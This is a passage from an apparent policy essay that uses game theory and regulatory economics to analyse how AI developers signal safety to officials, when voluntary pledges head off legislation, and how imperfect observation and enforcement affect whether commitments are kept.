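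| Cost to a careless firm | Careless firms that grant access | Officials' confidence | Careful firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 80% | 2 |
| 3 | 2 in 3 | 60% | 1 |
| 2.3 | All | 50% | 0.5 |

When granting access costs a careless firm 4, careless firms imitate careful ones until officials are only 80% confident that a firm granting access is careful. At that point the treatment it receives is worth 4, so careless firms no longer gain by imitating. When access costs a careless firm 2.3, every firm grants it and officials learn nothing. Careful firms then lose most of the benefit of being careful, even though their own behavior hasn't changed.

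Officials can also make an informative signal useless by rewarding it too generously. If lighter treatment were worth 10 in the original example, a careless firm would pay the full 9 to send the signal and still gain.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* analyses how AI makes it easier for a worse type to imitate a better one. The worse type saves more from AI assistance and adopts it first, which narrows the better type's advantage in producing the signal and can lead both types to send the same one. The advantage grows again once the better type also adopts AI. Developers' safety reports may be vulnerable to this. A long and careful-looking risk assessment once required people who understood the risks, but a company can now have a language model draft one. Officials should probably give less weight to how polished these reports are and more to their test results.

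### Paying now or paying later

Giving evaluators access burdens the developer whether or not it later behaves well. Other signals penalise only a party that breaks its word. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) calls the first method *sinking costs* and the second *tying hands*. A leader sinks costs by mobilising troops, which he has to pay for whatever happens, and ties his hands by making a public threat, because voters will punish him if he doesn't carry it out.

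Suppose a patient developer plans to sell to the government for years and will test its models as promised. The government's trust is worth 12 to it, after the cost of the tests. The same trust is worth 5 to a hasty developer, which plans to skip the tests because they would cost it more than that. If developers can win trust by spending 6 on a testing laboratory, the patient one would gain 6 and the hasty one would lose 1, so only the patient one spends the money. If they can instead win trust by signing a contract to forfeit 6 for skipping the tests, again only the patient one signs, but it keeps the full 12 because it never has to pay the forfeit.

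This is why the leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands, though they also run a greater risk of war because retreating becomes harder. They never bluff with either method, because a leader who signaled and then gave way when challenged would be worse off for having signaled.

The contract deters a hasty developer only if officials are likely enough to notice that it skipped the tests. If they have an even chance of noticing, the developer expects to forfeit 3 but still gain 2 on balance, so it signs. Having to pay for a laboratory up front deters this developer even if nobody checks. A regulator with few inspectors should therefore prefer signals that developers pay for in advance. But a developer that owns a laboratory has no obligation to use it, so the regulator may still want a contract requiring it to do so.

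Public promises also become more informative as a dispute goes on. In Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, the penalty for backing down grows as a public confrontation continues, and each side can learn from the other's willingness to stay in it.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They added two mechanisms from the scholarly literature to Fearon's two. A sender pays *instalment costs* over time, after sending the signal. It pays *reducible costs* up front but can recover some of the money later, depending on what it does.

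| Mechanism | When the developer pays | A developer's action |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | When it breaks its word | Signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Anthropic's detailed report on a model it did not release to the public |
| Instalment costs | For as long as the restraint lasts | Anthropic's decision to withhold that model |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of recovering some of it | Meta's delay of an AI agent to improve its security |

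The model in the middle rows is Claude Mythos Preview. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic decided that the model's skill at cyberattacks made a broad release irresponsible, and published a 244-page report on it in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could prepare their defences. The work on the report was a sunk cost, while the sales Anthropic gave up were an instalment cost that grew each month it withheld a general release. To judge the strength of this signal, an official would need to know how much Anthropic could have earned from a general release and how much it earned from the partners instead.

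Imbrie, Daniels and Toner illustrated instalment costs with Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its first Claude model until a competitor released a similarly capable product.

Meta's delay of its agent is harder to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that labs face "significant" liability if their models cause harm, and that any lab that neglected to make its models behave as intended would fall behind (Thomas, Reuters, September 2026). If he is right, a company that cared only about profit would also have delayed the agent, so officials should not take the delay as a sign of unusual care. They can learn about a firm's character only from sacrifices that a less careful firm would have refused to make.

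### Evidence that isn't a promise

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that most discussion of signals in AI policy focuses too narrowly on commitments that companies announce. Anything outsiders can see a company do, or fail to do, may be a signal, and the company can't choose which of its actions they interpret. Officials could look at how it divides its computing power, how often it delays a release, or what happens to employees who raise concerns.

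A declaration of principles may be sincere and still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because the employees who wrote it may not be the people who decide when to release a model. Rosenstock says that nobody can detect intentions directly, and recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle can't do it. By contrast, harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. A signal can also be credible because sending it requires a sacrifice. In a model of repeated cooperation by Rosenstock and O'Connor, players who had cheated could apologise. Cooperation could evolve when apologies were hard to fake or reduced the apologiser's payoff, provided the same players dealt with each other enough times.

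Zuckerberg wrote in September that Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to products for users rather than to AI that improves itself. How Meta actually uses that power would be informative and hard to fake, but his description of it is cheap talk until someone checks it.

Officials also change the meaning of a signal when they reward it. Rosenstock gives the example of British colonial officials who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. If an agency gave lighter treatment to companies with large safety teams, some companies would move existing staff into those teams on paper. Using several indicators makes this harder. Small distortions are especially likely to survive, because people abandon a label when sellers abuse it badly but tolerate minor misuse. The phrase "independent testing" could gradually lose much of its meaning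 as companies apply it to short evaluations. A company can also mislead without saying anything false, by publishing only the tests on which its model did well.

A regulator can infer less from a developer not sending an expensive signal than from a developer sending one. Rosenstock notes that some signals may cost too much for a company competing to survive, and that even well-meaning developers may be unable to afford better practices alone. Such a developer has good reason to ask for a law that applies to all developers.

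### When a developer asks to be regulated

A developer may ask for a safety law because it wants to harm its competitors. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a firm can profit from higher costs in its own industry if they hurt its rivals more. Suppose a large developer earns 60 a year, a small one earns 8, and a new licensing rule costs each of them 10 a year. The small developer closes, and the large one gains customers worth 15 a year. Its profit rises to 65, so it would welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer.

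Suppose a developer cares about safety and values better testing at 20. Testing costs 10, and a developer that tests alone also loses 30 in sales to faster rivals, so it doesn't test. If a law makes every developer test, it pays only the 10 and is better off by 10. A developer that doesn't care about safety can also want a law that binds its competitors, so officials can't tell the two apart by the request alone.

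In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into rules that would serve its own interests. He also blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers. He pointed out that California's safety law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

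The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups. If the licensing rule in the example exempted the small developer, the large one would pay 10 and gain no customers. But the exemption doesn't settle whether Anthropic wanted to burden rivals of its own size. Anthropic would spend little to comply with a law requiring safeguards it already has, while a large competitor without them would spend more.

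The charge that developers seek regulation to keep out competitors returned in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development and for antitrust law to let rivals coordinate the slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies seeking regulation were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that a simultaneous request for an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration as a whole.

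Amodei had asked for only a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Other developers questioned the request. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, said a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Zuckerberg argued that each lab could slow down or hire independent evaluators by itself, as Meta had done without asking others to go first.

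Zuckerberg's test is useful but too strict. A sincere developer may be unable to slow down alone, because its rivals would take its customers. It has less excuse for putting off measures that would hurt its business less, such as publishing unflattering test results. If the companies keep their September 2026 pledges to admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company), that will be good evidence of sincerity.

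The specific rules a company seeks reveal more about its motives than its general call for regulation. A company that wants to keep out competitors would resist exemptions for small firms and prefer requirements with high fixed costs. One worried about safety should accept rules that are expensive for itself, including liability for its own models. Suppose officials think a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving, and expect 90% of sincere companies but only 30% of self-serving ones to support an exemption for small firms. If the company supports the exemption, they should raise their estimate of the probability that it is sincere from 50% to 75%. Its private lobbying would be better evidence, because a self-serving company can support the exemption in public and privately ask legislators to delete it.

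A regulator can also learn from the scope of the antitrust exemption a developer seeks. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is more than Amodei's phrase suggests. Several experts told Reuters that antitrust law already permits companies to share information about cybersecurity, so a developer that wanted only to exchange warnings about dangerous behaviour could probably do so without an exemption. An agreement on the pace of development, however, could also protect the companies' profits from competition. A sincere developer should be willing to let government officials attend the talks and to let the exemption expire.

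A developer's motive for supporting a rule matters less when officials can estimate the rule's costs and benefits for themselves, but a great deal when the case for the rule rests on the developer's own account of the danger, such as Amodei's warning that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within six months. A developer that wants strict rules for everyone has a reason to exaggerate such dangers rather than understate them. In the cheap-talk model, officials would therefore learn more from its admission that a risk is small than from its warning that a risk is large.

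## Can a voluntary pledge head off a law?

A developer facing a bill may offer to do part of what the bill requires, hoping that legislators will drop the rest. Economists have studied this bargain since the 1990s, mostly in cases involving polluters. In *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, Glachant (2004) observed that governments almost everywhere had begun to use voluntary agreements in environmental policy, and that firms accepted many of them only because the alternative was legislation. Such an agreement can benefit the public, depending on how likely the law was to pass and what happens if the firm doesn't comply.

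### What a dropped bill is worth

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a firm and a regulator who negotiate before the legislature acts. If they fail to agree, a law passes with a probability that both know and neither can change.

Suppose a bill would require 100 units of precaution, such as days of testing, and has a 40% chance of passing. Taking s units of precaution costs the firm s²/100, so each unit costs more than the one before. The law would cost the firm 100 if it passed, so its expected cost is 40. A pledge of 40 units costs 16. The regulator can expect 40 units either way, so if she values precaution in proportion to its amount, she loses nothing by accepting the pledge instead of the bill, and the firm saves 24 on average.

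The firm saves money because it avoids the last and most expensive units. It would still rather pledge any amount up to 63 units, which would cost it 40, than risk a law. The two sides therefore bargain over pledges between 40 and 63 units.

| Chance that the bill passes | Least the regulator accepts | Most the firm offers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 units | 32 units |
| 25% | 25 units | 50 units |
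| 40% | 40 units | 63 units |
| 90% | 90 units | 95 units |

If the chance of a law falls to 10%, a firm in the stronger bargaining position can settle by pledging 10 units, which cost it 1. Officials who announce that they will never legislate should therefore expect very small pledges.

A pledge of 40 units gives the public 60 fewer than if the bill had passed and 40 more than if it had failed. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so critics and defenders of the pledge can each choose the comparison that suits them.

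The regulator may also accept fewer than 40 units if she counts the firm's costs as a loss to society. Suppose each unit is worth 2 to the public. The ideal amount is then 100 units, because the hundredth unit costs about 2. The law would yield a net benefit of 200 − 100 = 100, or 40 on average. A pledge of 23 units yields about the same, so she could accept it without lowering expected social welfare. But the people the precautions protect would get 23 units instead of an expected 40, and the firm would get the difference in lower costs.

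In this example, a unit of precaution costs the same under a pledge as under a law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, point out that a voluntary agreement may be cheaper, because it can let the firm choose its methods and can reduce administrative costs. That would widen the range of pledges worth making.

### When the firm moves first

A firm can act before a regulator opens negotiations. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves before anyone has organised to demand a law. Consumers see what the firms have done, then decide whether a political campaign is worth the effort.

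Suppose the bill still has a 40% chance of passing, but only if the public campaigns for it, and campaigning takes effort that the public values at 20 units of precaution. The firm has already adopted 50 units and cannot reverse this. A campaign would have a 40% chance of adding another 50 units, an expected gain of 20, which is no more than the effort it takes, so the public doesn't campaign. The firm pays 25 instead of an expected 40, and the public has 50 units. If the firm had done nothing, the public would have campaigned and expected 40 units, minus the 20 units of effort.

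| Cost of a campaign | Precaution needed to prevent it | Cost of that precaution to the firm | What happens | Public's expected gain, less campaign costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 units | 56 | The firm does nothing and the public campaigns | 30 |
| 20 | 50 units | 25 | The firm adopts 50 units | 50 |
| 30 | 25 units | 6 | The firm adopts 25 units | 25 |
| 40 | None | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The public does best in the second row, where campaigning is moderately hard. When campaigning is easier, the firm finds it too expensive to satisfy people and risks the bill passing instead. When it is harder, a small concession is enough to stop people from campaigning. A developer's early restraint may therefore leave the public better off, if the restraint is real and people could plausibly have organised without it.

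Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to release less. Membership is an imperfect measure because places where more people join these groups may also have more customers and employees who care about pollution. The finding supports the claim that firms respond to a threat, but does not show that their response prevented any laws.

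A firm that moves first can also weaken a regulator who was about to negotiate. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* analyses a firm that can commit itself before the regulator chooses a policy. This early commitment raises social welfare if the regulator can only impose a mandatory rule, but lowers it if she would have negotiated a voluntary agreement. An agency that plans to negotiate a code of practice with AI developers may therefore have reason to regret that the developers have already published their own safety policies.

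### Pledges that no court will enforce

The 40-unit pledge heads off the bill only if legislators expect the firm to keep it. But once legislators abandon the bill, the firm can save 16 by dropping the pledge. If they would notice and revive the bill with the same 40% chance of success, dropping the pledge would cost the firm an expected 40, so it keeps the pledge. If they have turned to other issues and a revived bill would have only a 10% chance, the expected loss is 10, less than the 16 saved, so the firm drops the pledge. It can then offer 10 units to prevent the revival. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

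Glachant made this problem the centre of his model, because hardly any voluntary agreements with polluters were legally binding. The regulator and the firm first agree on an amount of precaution. If the firm breaks the agreement, her only remedy is to ask Congress for a law. The firm then lobbies Congress by offering campaign contributions in return for a weaker law, and legislators weigh the contributions against public welfare. The firm keeps its pledge only if

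cost of the pledge ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying),

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the firm cares today about a cost it would bear later. A firm with a low δ may sign an agreement it has no intention of keeping, just to postpone the law.

This example uses the earlier figures, with each unit of precaution again worth 2 to the public. Legislators place weight w on public welfare and 1 − w on contributions. Lobbying then leads to a law requiring 100w units, which costs the firm 100w² to obey. The firm also pays 100w(1 − w) in contributions, so its total burden is 100w. The largest pledge it would keep is 100√(δw) units. The table uses δ = 0.7.

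| Legislators' weight on public welfare | Law that Congress would pass | Cost of obeying it | Contributions | Largest pledge the firm would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 units | 4 | 16 | 37 units |
| 0.4 | 40 units | 16 | 24 | 53 units |
| 0.7 | 70 units | 49 | 21 | 70 units |
| 0.9 | 90 units | 81 | 9 | 79 units |

In the first two rows the regulator can get more from a pledge than from Congress. Lobbying has weakened the law, but it costs the firm money, and the firm would rather spend some of that money on precaution. In the last row Congress is hard to sway and would pass a strict law, but the firm, which discounts the future, would not keep a pledge that strict. With these figures the regulator can get more from a pledge than from the law only if δ is greater than w.

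*Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, published by Glachant in 2007, finds that such agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. In the 2004 version of the model, by contrast, a patient firm's agreement did better than legislation when Congress was hard to sway, and an impatient firm's did better when Congress was easy to sway. The effect of lobbying evidently depends on details of the model that nobody has measured for AI.

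Patience matters in both versions, and AI developers may have little of it. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it within months will care less about a law that might arrive in two years. If it pledges to delay risky releases, the regulator should ask how much it will lose by waiting once its next model is ready, and how quickly she could revive a bill.

### Pledges by a whole industry

A bill usually threatens many firms at once, and each would like the others to prevent it. Suppose five developers face the bill in the example, and legislators will drop it in return for a total of 200 units. If all five contribute equally, each provides 40 units at a cost of 16. If one refuses, the other four must provide 50 each, at a cost of 25. That is still less than the expected cost of 40 they would otherwise face, so they contribute and the fifth developer avoids the bill at no cost. But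 if a second developer refuses, the remaining three would have to provide 67 units each at a cost of 44, and the pledge collapses. Four developers therefore take part, and each knows that the pledge would collapse if it left.

Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found the same pattern in a model where an industry must meet an overall emissions target to avoid a tax. Some firms have an incentive to take part even though others free-ride, so a joint pledge can survive a holdout. But in the example every developer would prefer to be the one that stays out, and in a real industry they might lose a lot of time finding out which one will.

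A pledge is also less persuasive when some companies don't join. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments that tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

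This is better evidence that pledges can head off laws than anything in the models, though the subjects were in an experiment, not deciding whether a bill passed. It also suggests that the regulator in the example may be too demanding. She insists on 40 units because she has calculated what the bill is worth, but voters and officials who haven't done so might settle for less. The pledges the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 could have had this effect whether or not the companies kept them.

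### Responsible Care

The best-known test of a pledge without penalties comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies elsewhere faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. A few years later the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes of practice that its members had to subscribe to. In its early years the programme had no independent inspection and no explicit penalties for firms that ignored the codes.

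King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme reduced their pollution faster than other chemical firms. They compared changes in the toxic releases that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, giving more weight to the more dangerous chemicals. They did not find that members improved faster and, if anything, members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because firms can join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

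One objection is that the firms that joined were not a random sample. Large, well-known companies had more to gain from membership, and their emissions might have followed a different path anyway. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by comparing members' plants with statistically similar ones over a longer period. Their result was worse for the programme, as members' plants had raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to the others.

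The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), finding that the programme had reduced accidents at members' plants. A possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and makes the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions and seldom know about it. If so, an AI developer's pledge to prevent failures that would embarrass it deserves more trust than a pledge to prevent harms that outsiders would struggle to trace to it.

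The association later added certification by outside auditors, so the studies of its early years cannot show how well the programme works now. They also did not measure whether Responsible Care prevented any legislation. But the early record is consistent with a literature review by Bryden et al. (2012), which found that some of the most effective voluntary agreements are the least voluntary, with substantial disincentives for staying out and sanctions for breaking the terms. The review recommended ambitious, clearly defined targets and robust monitoring, ideally with independent verification.

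### Pledges with penalties in an AI race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled developers who can choose whether to make a pledge but face a penalty for breaking one. Two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one spends nothing on them and moves at a higher speed s. If the unsafe developer wins, there is a probability r that a disaster wipes out all its gains.

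When the prize is much larger than everything else at stake, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if r, the risk from unsafe development, is greater than 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize, so developers who copy whatever has been most profitable end up safe only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but they tend to become unsafe. Above 78%, they choose safety without any rule.

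When the risk is below 33%, fast and unsafe development is the better outcome in the model, so penalising all unsafe behaviour does harm by suppressing it. A regulator could avoid this by penalising only high-risk projects, but she may not know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to safety. Before the race, each can offer to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. The penalty applies only to a developer that makes the pledge and then breaks it. Either its rival or an outside institution slows it down.

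The simulations followed a population of 100 developers that imitated successful strategies. When the risk was low, developers that refused to sign the pledge and openly took risks came to dominate. Across much of the middle range of risk, the dominant strategy was to sign, develop safely with others who signed, and punish those who cheated. In that range, the option to sign made unsafe development less common than penalties alone did. It changed outcomes little at low and high risk. Results were similar when an institution imposed the penalties.

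The pledge works because it is conditional. If a rival refuses to sign, the developers that were willing to sign race unsafely too, so the rival gains nothing by refusing. A developer that promised to be safe whatever its rivals did would give up this leverage over them. The pledge deters cheating only if the penalty is effective. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed the pledge and then broke it.

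The model also assumes that signatories can see who has cheated, which is often the hardest part in practice. Only developers lose anything in the model's disasters, so a one-in-four chance of catastrophe counts as acceptable if their prize is large enough to justify the risk. Including harm to the public would narrow the range of risks where unsafe development is better for everyone, and so weaken the case against penalising developers that refuse to sign.

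All the results come from chosen parameters rather than data from real companies. They also offer little support for pledges without sanctions. The version published in *Technology in Society* (2022) acknowledges that binding commitments backed by sanctions go beyond the usual idea of soft law and are closer to legally enforced regulation.

### When firms need the law themselves

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case where the firm should want a law, rather than want to avoid one as it has so far. A general developer builds a model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and may make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

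In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety and the firms split it evenly. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost a firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety level is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Both would be better off if each added 0.5. Safety would then be 1, and each would earn 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. But if they agree to this and the general developer adds its share first, the specialist can earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, which leaves the general developer with 0.125. The general developer foresees this, so it does not invest more. A law that requires a safety level of 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the finished product solves the problem, because the specialist can no longer break its promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest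 that this may be why some firms openly call for regulation, and note that the firms would be willing to pay for it.

A weak law that applies only to the specialist can instead make the product less safe. Suppose it requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 that the firms would have reached without it. The general developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The specialist does so because it still earns slightly more than zero. The general developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. With these figures, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and one of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter.

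| Rule | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| General developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires for any revenue split that gives both firms a share. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist again backfired in some cases, and rules that placed roughly equal demands on both firms could make both more profitable.

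These results rest on invented costs and revenues, and they assume that safety attracts customers. If customers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the firms gain much less from a law that makes them both invest. The model also assumes that penalties are strict enough for every firm that stays in the market to comply. Even so, the model gives legislators a reason to look closely at a developer that offers a pledge in return for moving a bill's duties onto the companies that use its models, because the resulting bill might be worse than no bill.

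## What changes when promises can be checked?

A commitment influences only people who know about it, and officials rarely see a developer's conduct directly. They rely on reports that may be late, incomplete or wrong. Game theorists have studied how much a commitment is worth when the other side sees it imperfectly, and their earliest answer was that it might be worth nothing.

### Imperfect reports

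Models of commitment usually assume that one side moves first and that the other sees exactly what it did. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) separated the two assumptions and found that even a slight error in observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose a developer decides whether to test a model, and a regulator then chooses light or strict rules. Each cell below gives the developer's payoff, then the regulator's. The developer's payoffs come from Bagwell's example, which Turocy (2016) works through by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The regulator's payoffs are shifted so that she prefers tested models, but this shift doesn't affect her choice of rules.

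| | Light rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Developer skips the tests** | 6, 1 | 4, 2 |

Skipping the tests raises the developer's payoff by 1 under either set of rules. But if the regulator can see whether the developer tested, she rewards testing with light rules, which are worth 2 more to the developer than strict ones. So the developer tests and gets a payoff of 5 instead of 4.

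Suppose the regulator sees only a report, which is right 99% of the time. If she is certain that the developer tested, she will treat any report to the contrary as an error and keep the rules light. The developer could then skip the tests and get 6. Since she can work this out, she can't be certain that it tested. If she is certain that it skipped the tests, she will dismiss any favourable report and impose strict rules, so the developer has no reason to test. The only equilibrium in *pure strategies*, where neither side chooses at random, is for the developer to skip the tests and the regulator to impose strict rules. The developer gets 4, as it would if she saw nothing.

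Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each side chooses its action with some probability. When errors are rare, the outcome of this equilibrium is close to the outcome under perfect observation. In the example, the developer tests 99% of the time. A report that it skipped the tests is then as likely to be true as false, so the regulator has no reason to dismiss it. She imposes strict rules after 51% of such reports, just enough to make testing as profitable as skipping for the developer.

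| Accuracy of reports | How often the developer tests | Strict rules after a bad report | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 51% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 63% | 4.88 |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 4.67 |
| Below 75% | Never | Always | 4.00 |

The two results differ in whether the regulator has any doubt about the developer. A small doubt gives her a reason to read the reports. If she has none, they can't change her mind, so the developer gains nothing by earning a good report.

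Theorists disagree about which of the two equilibria to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the one favourable to commitment. But Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, studied a wide variety of ways players might learn or evolve and found that almost all of them allow the equilibrium in which the first mover has no advantage.

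Experienced players in a laboratory kept most of the advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students in Berlin play a similar game for money, with signals that were wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time. With 1% errors, 19 of 20 first movers were committing themselves by the fifth round. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 of 20 in the first round to 14 in the fifth. In a separate ten-round session with 10% errors, 9 of 11 committed themselves in each of the last three rounds. Second movers mostly took signals at face value, disregarding only 16 of the 212 indicating that the first mover had committed.

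This is good evidence that honest mistakes in reporting don't make commitment useless. But the errors in the experiment were random, determined by drawing numbered chips from an urn, whereas a developer can try to produce errors in its own favour. Suppose the regulator's reports are right about 99% of the developers that test, but a developer that skips its tests can doctor the records. If more than 49% of skipped tests pass for real ones, the example no longer has the favourable equilibrium. A regulator should therefore worry more about who writes the reports than about random errors.

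The regulator, as the second mover, also has to choose to check the developer's promise. Morgan and Várdy showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games even a small cost of looking makes commitment worthless to fully rational players. An agency that is sure a developer has tested won't pay inspectors to confirm it, and the developer can then stop testing. Commitment can keep some of its value if players are imperfectly rational, or if the second mover can choose how much to spend on precision. Pelosse modelled the second case in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024) and found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. A legislature can also avoid the problem by fixing a budget and a schedule for inspections, so that the agency doesn't decide each time whether looking is worthwhile.

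Observation is often partial as well as inaccurate. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) considered security problems in which an attacker can observe some aspects of a defender's actions but not others. Officials are in a similar position when they can read a developer's safety framework but can't see how its staff apply it. Publishing the framework then commits the developer to a text, but it commits the developer to act on that text only to the extent that someone can check whether it does.

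### What is a visible retreat worth?

In Muthoo's bargaining model, a party gets a larger share if backing down would cost it more. That cost usually depends on whether anyone notices. The following extension is an illustration made for this text, not a published result. If outsiders notice the firm's retreat with probability p, its effective cost of backing down is p times the full cost kF. Against a regulator with no such cost, its share becomes

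x = (1 + p·kF) / (2 + p·kF).

| Chance that outsiders notice a retreat | Effective cost when kF = 3 | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 71% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 62% |
| 0% | 0 | 50% |

A developer that intends to hold its position benefits if its customers and staff would recognise a concession. If the position concerns an obscure technical clause, the regulator can expect the developer to give way more easily.

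The same applies to the regulator. Suppose both sides have a full cost of 3, but the firm's retreats would be discovered only one time in five, while legislators would always notice the regulator's. The firm's share is then 1.6/5.6, or 29%, compared with 50% if both sides' retreats were always noticed.

### When is it worth keeping a promise?

A developer that cares only about its own payoff keeps a promise if

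chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking it.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives a simple example of an expected penalty. A $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction deters an offender about as much as a certain loss of $100. If detection were certain, a penalty of 25 would be enough to stop the developer from skipping its promised tests to save 20. When detection is uncertain, the same penalty is enough only if the chance of detection is at least 80%. If the chance is only 40%, the penalty has to be 50.

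Raising the penalty has limits as a substitute for hiring inspectors, even though it looks cheaper. A fine of 200 deters a start-up with assets of 50 no more than a fine of 50 does. Stigler adds that severe penalties for small offences remove the reason not to commit larger ones, since a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If an agency would shut down a developer for filing a report late, the developer has nothing further to lose by falsifying it.

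Whether inspections or fines deter more also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, showed that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, while the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. A developer that expects to fail unless it wins a race may act as if it likes risk, in which case more inspections would deter it more than larger fines.

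False accusations weaken deterrence because they reduce the benefit of behaving well. If inspectors catch 90% of developers that skip their tests but also wrongly accuse 20% of those that ran them, skipping the tests raises the chance of a penalty by only 70 percentage points. With a penalty of 25, skipping adds 17.5 to a developer's expected penalty, which is less than the 20 it saves. Without the false accusations, it would add 22.5, which is enough to deter skipping.

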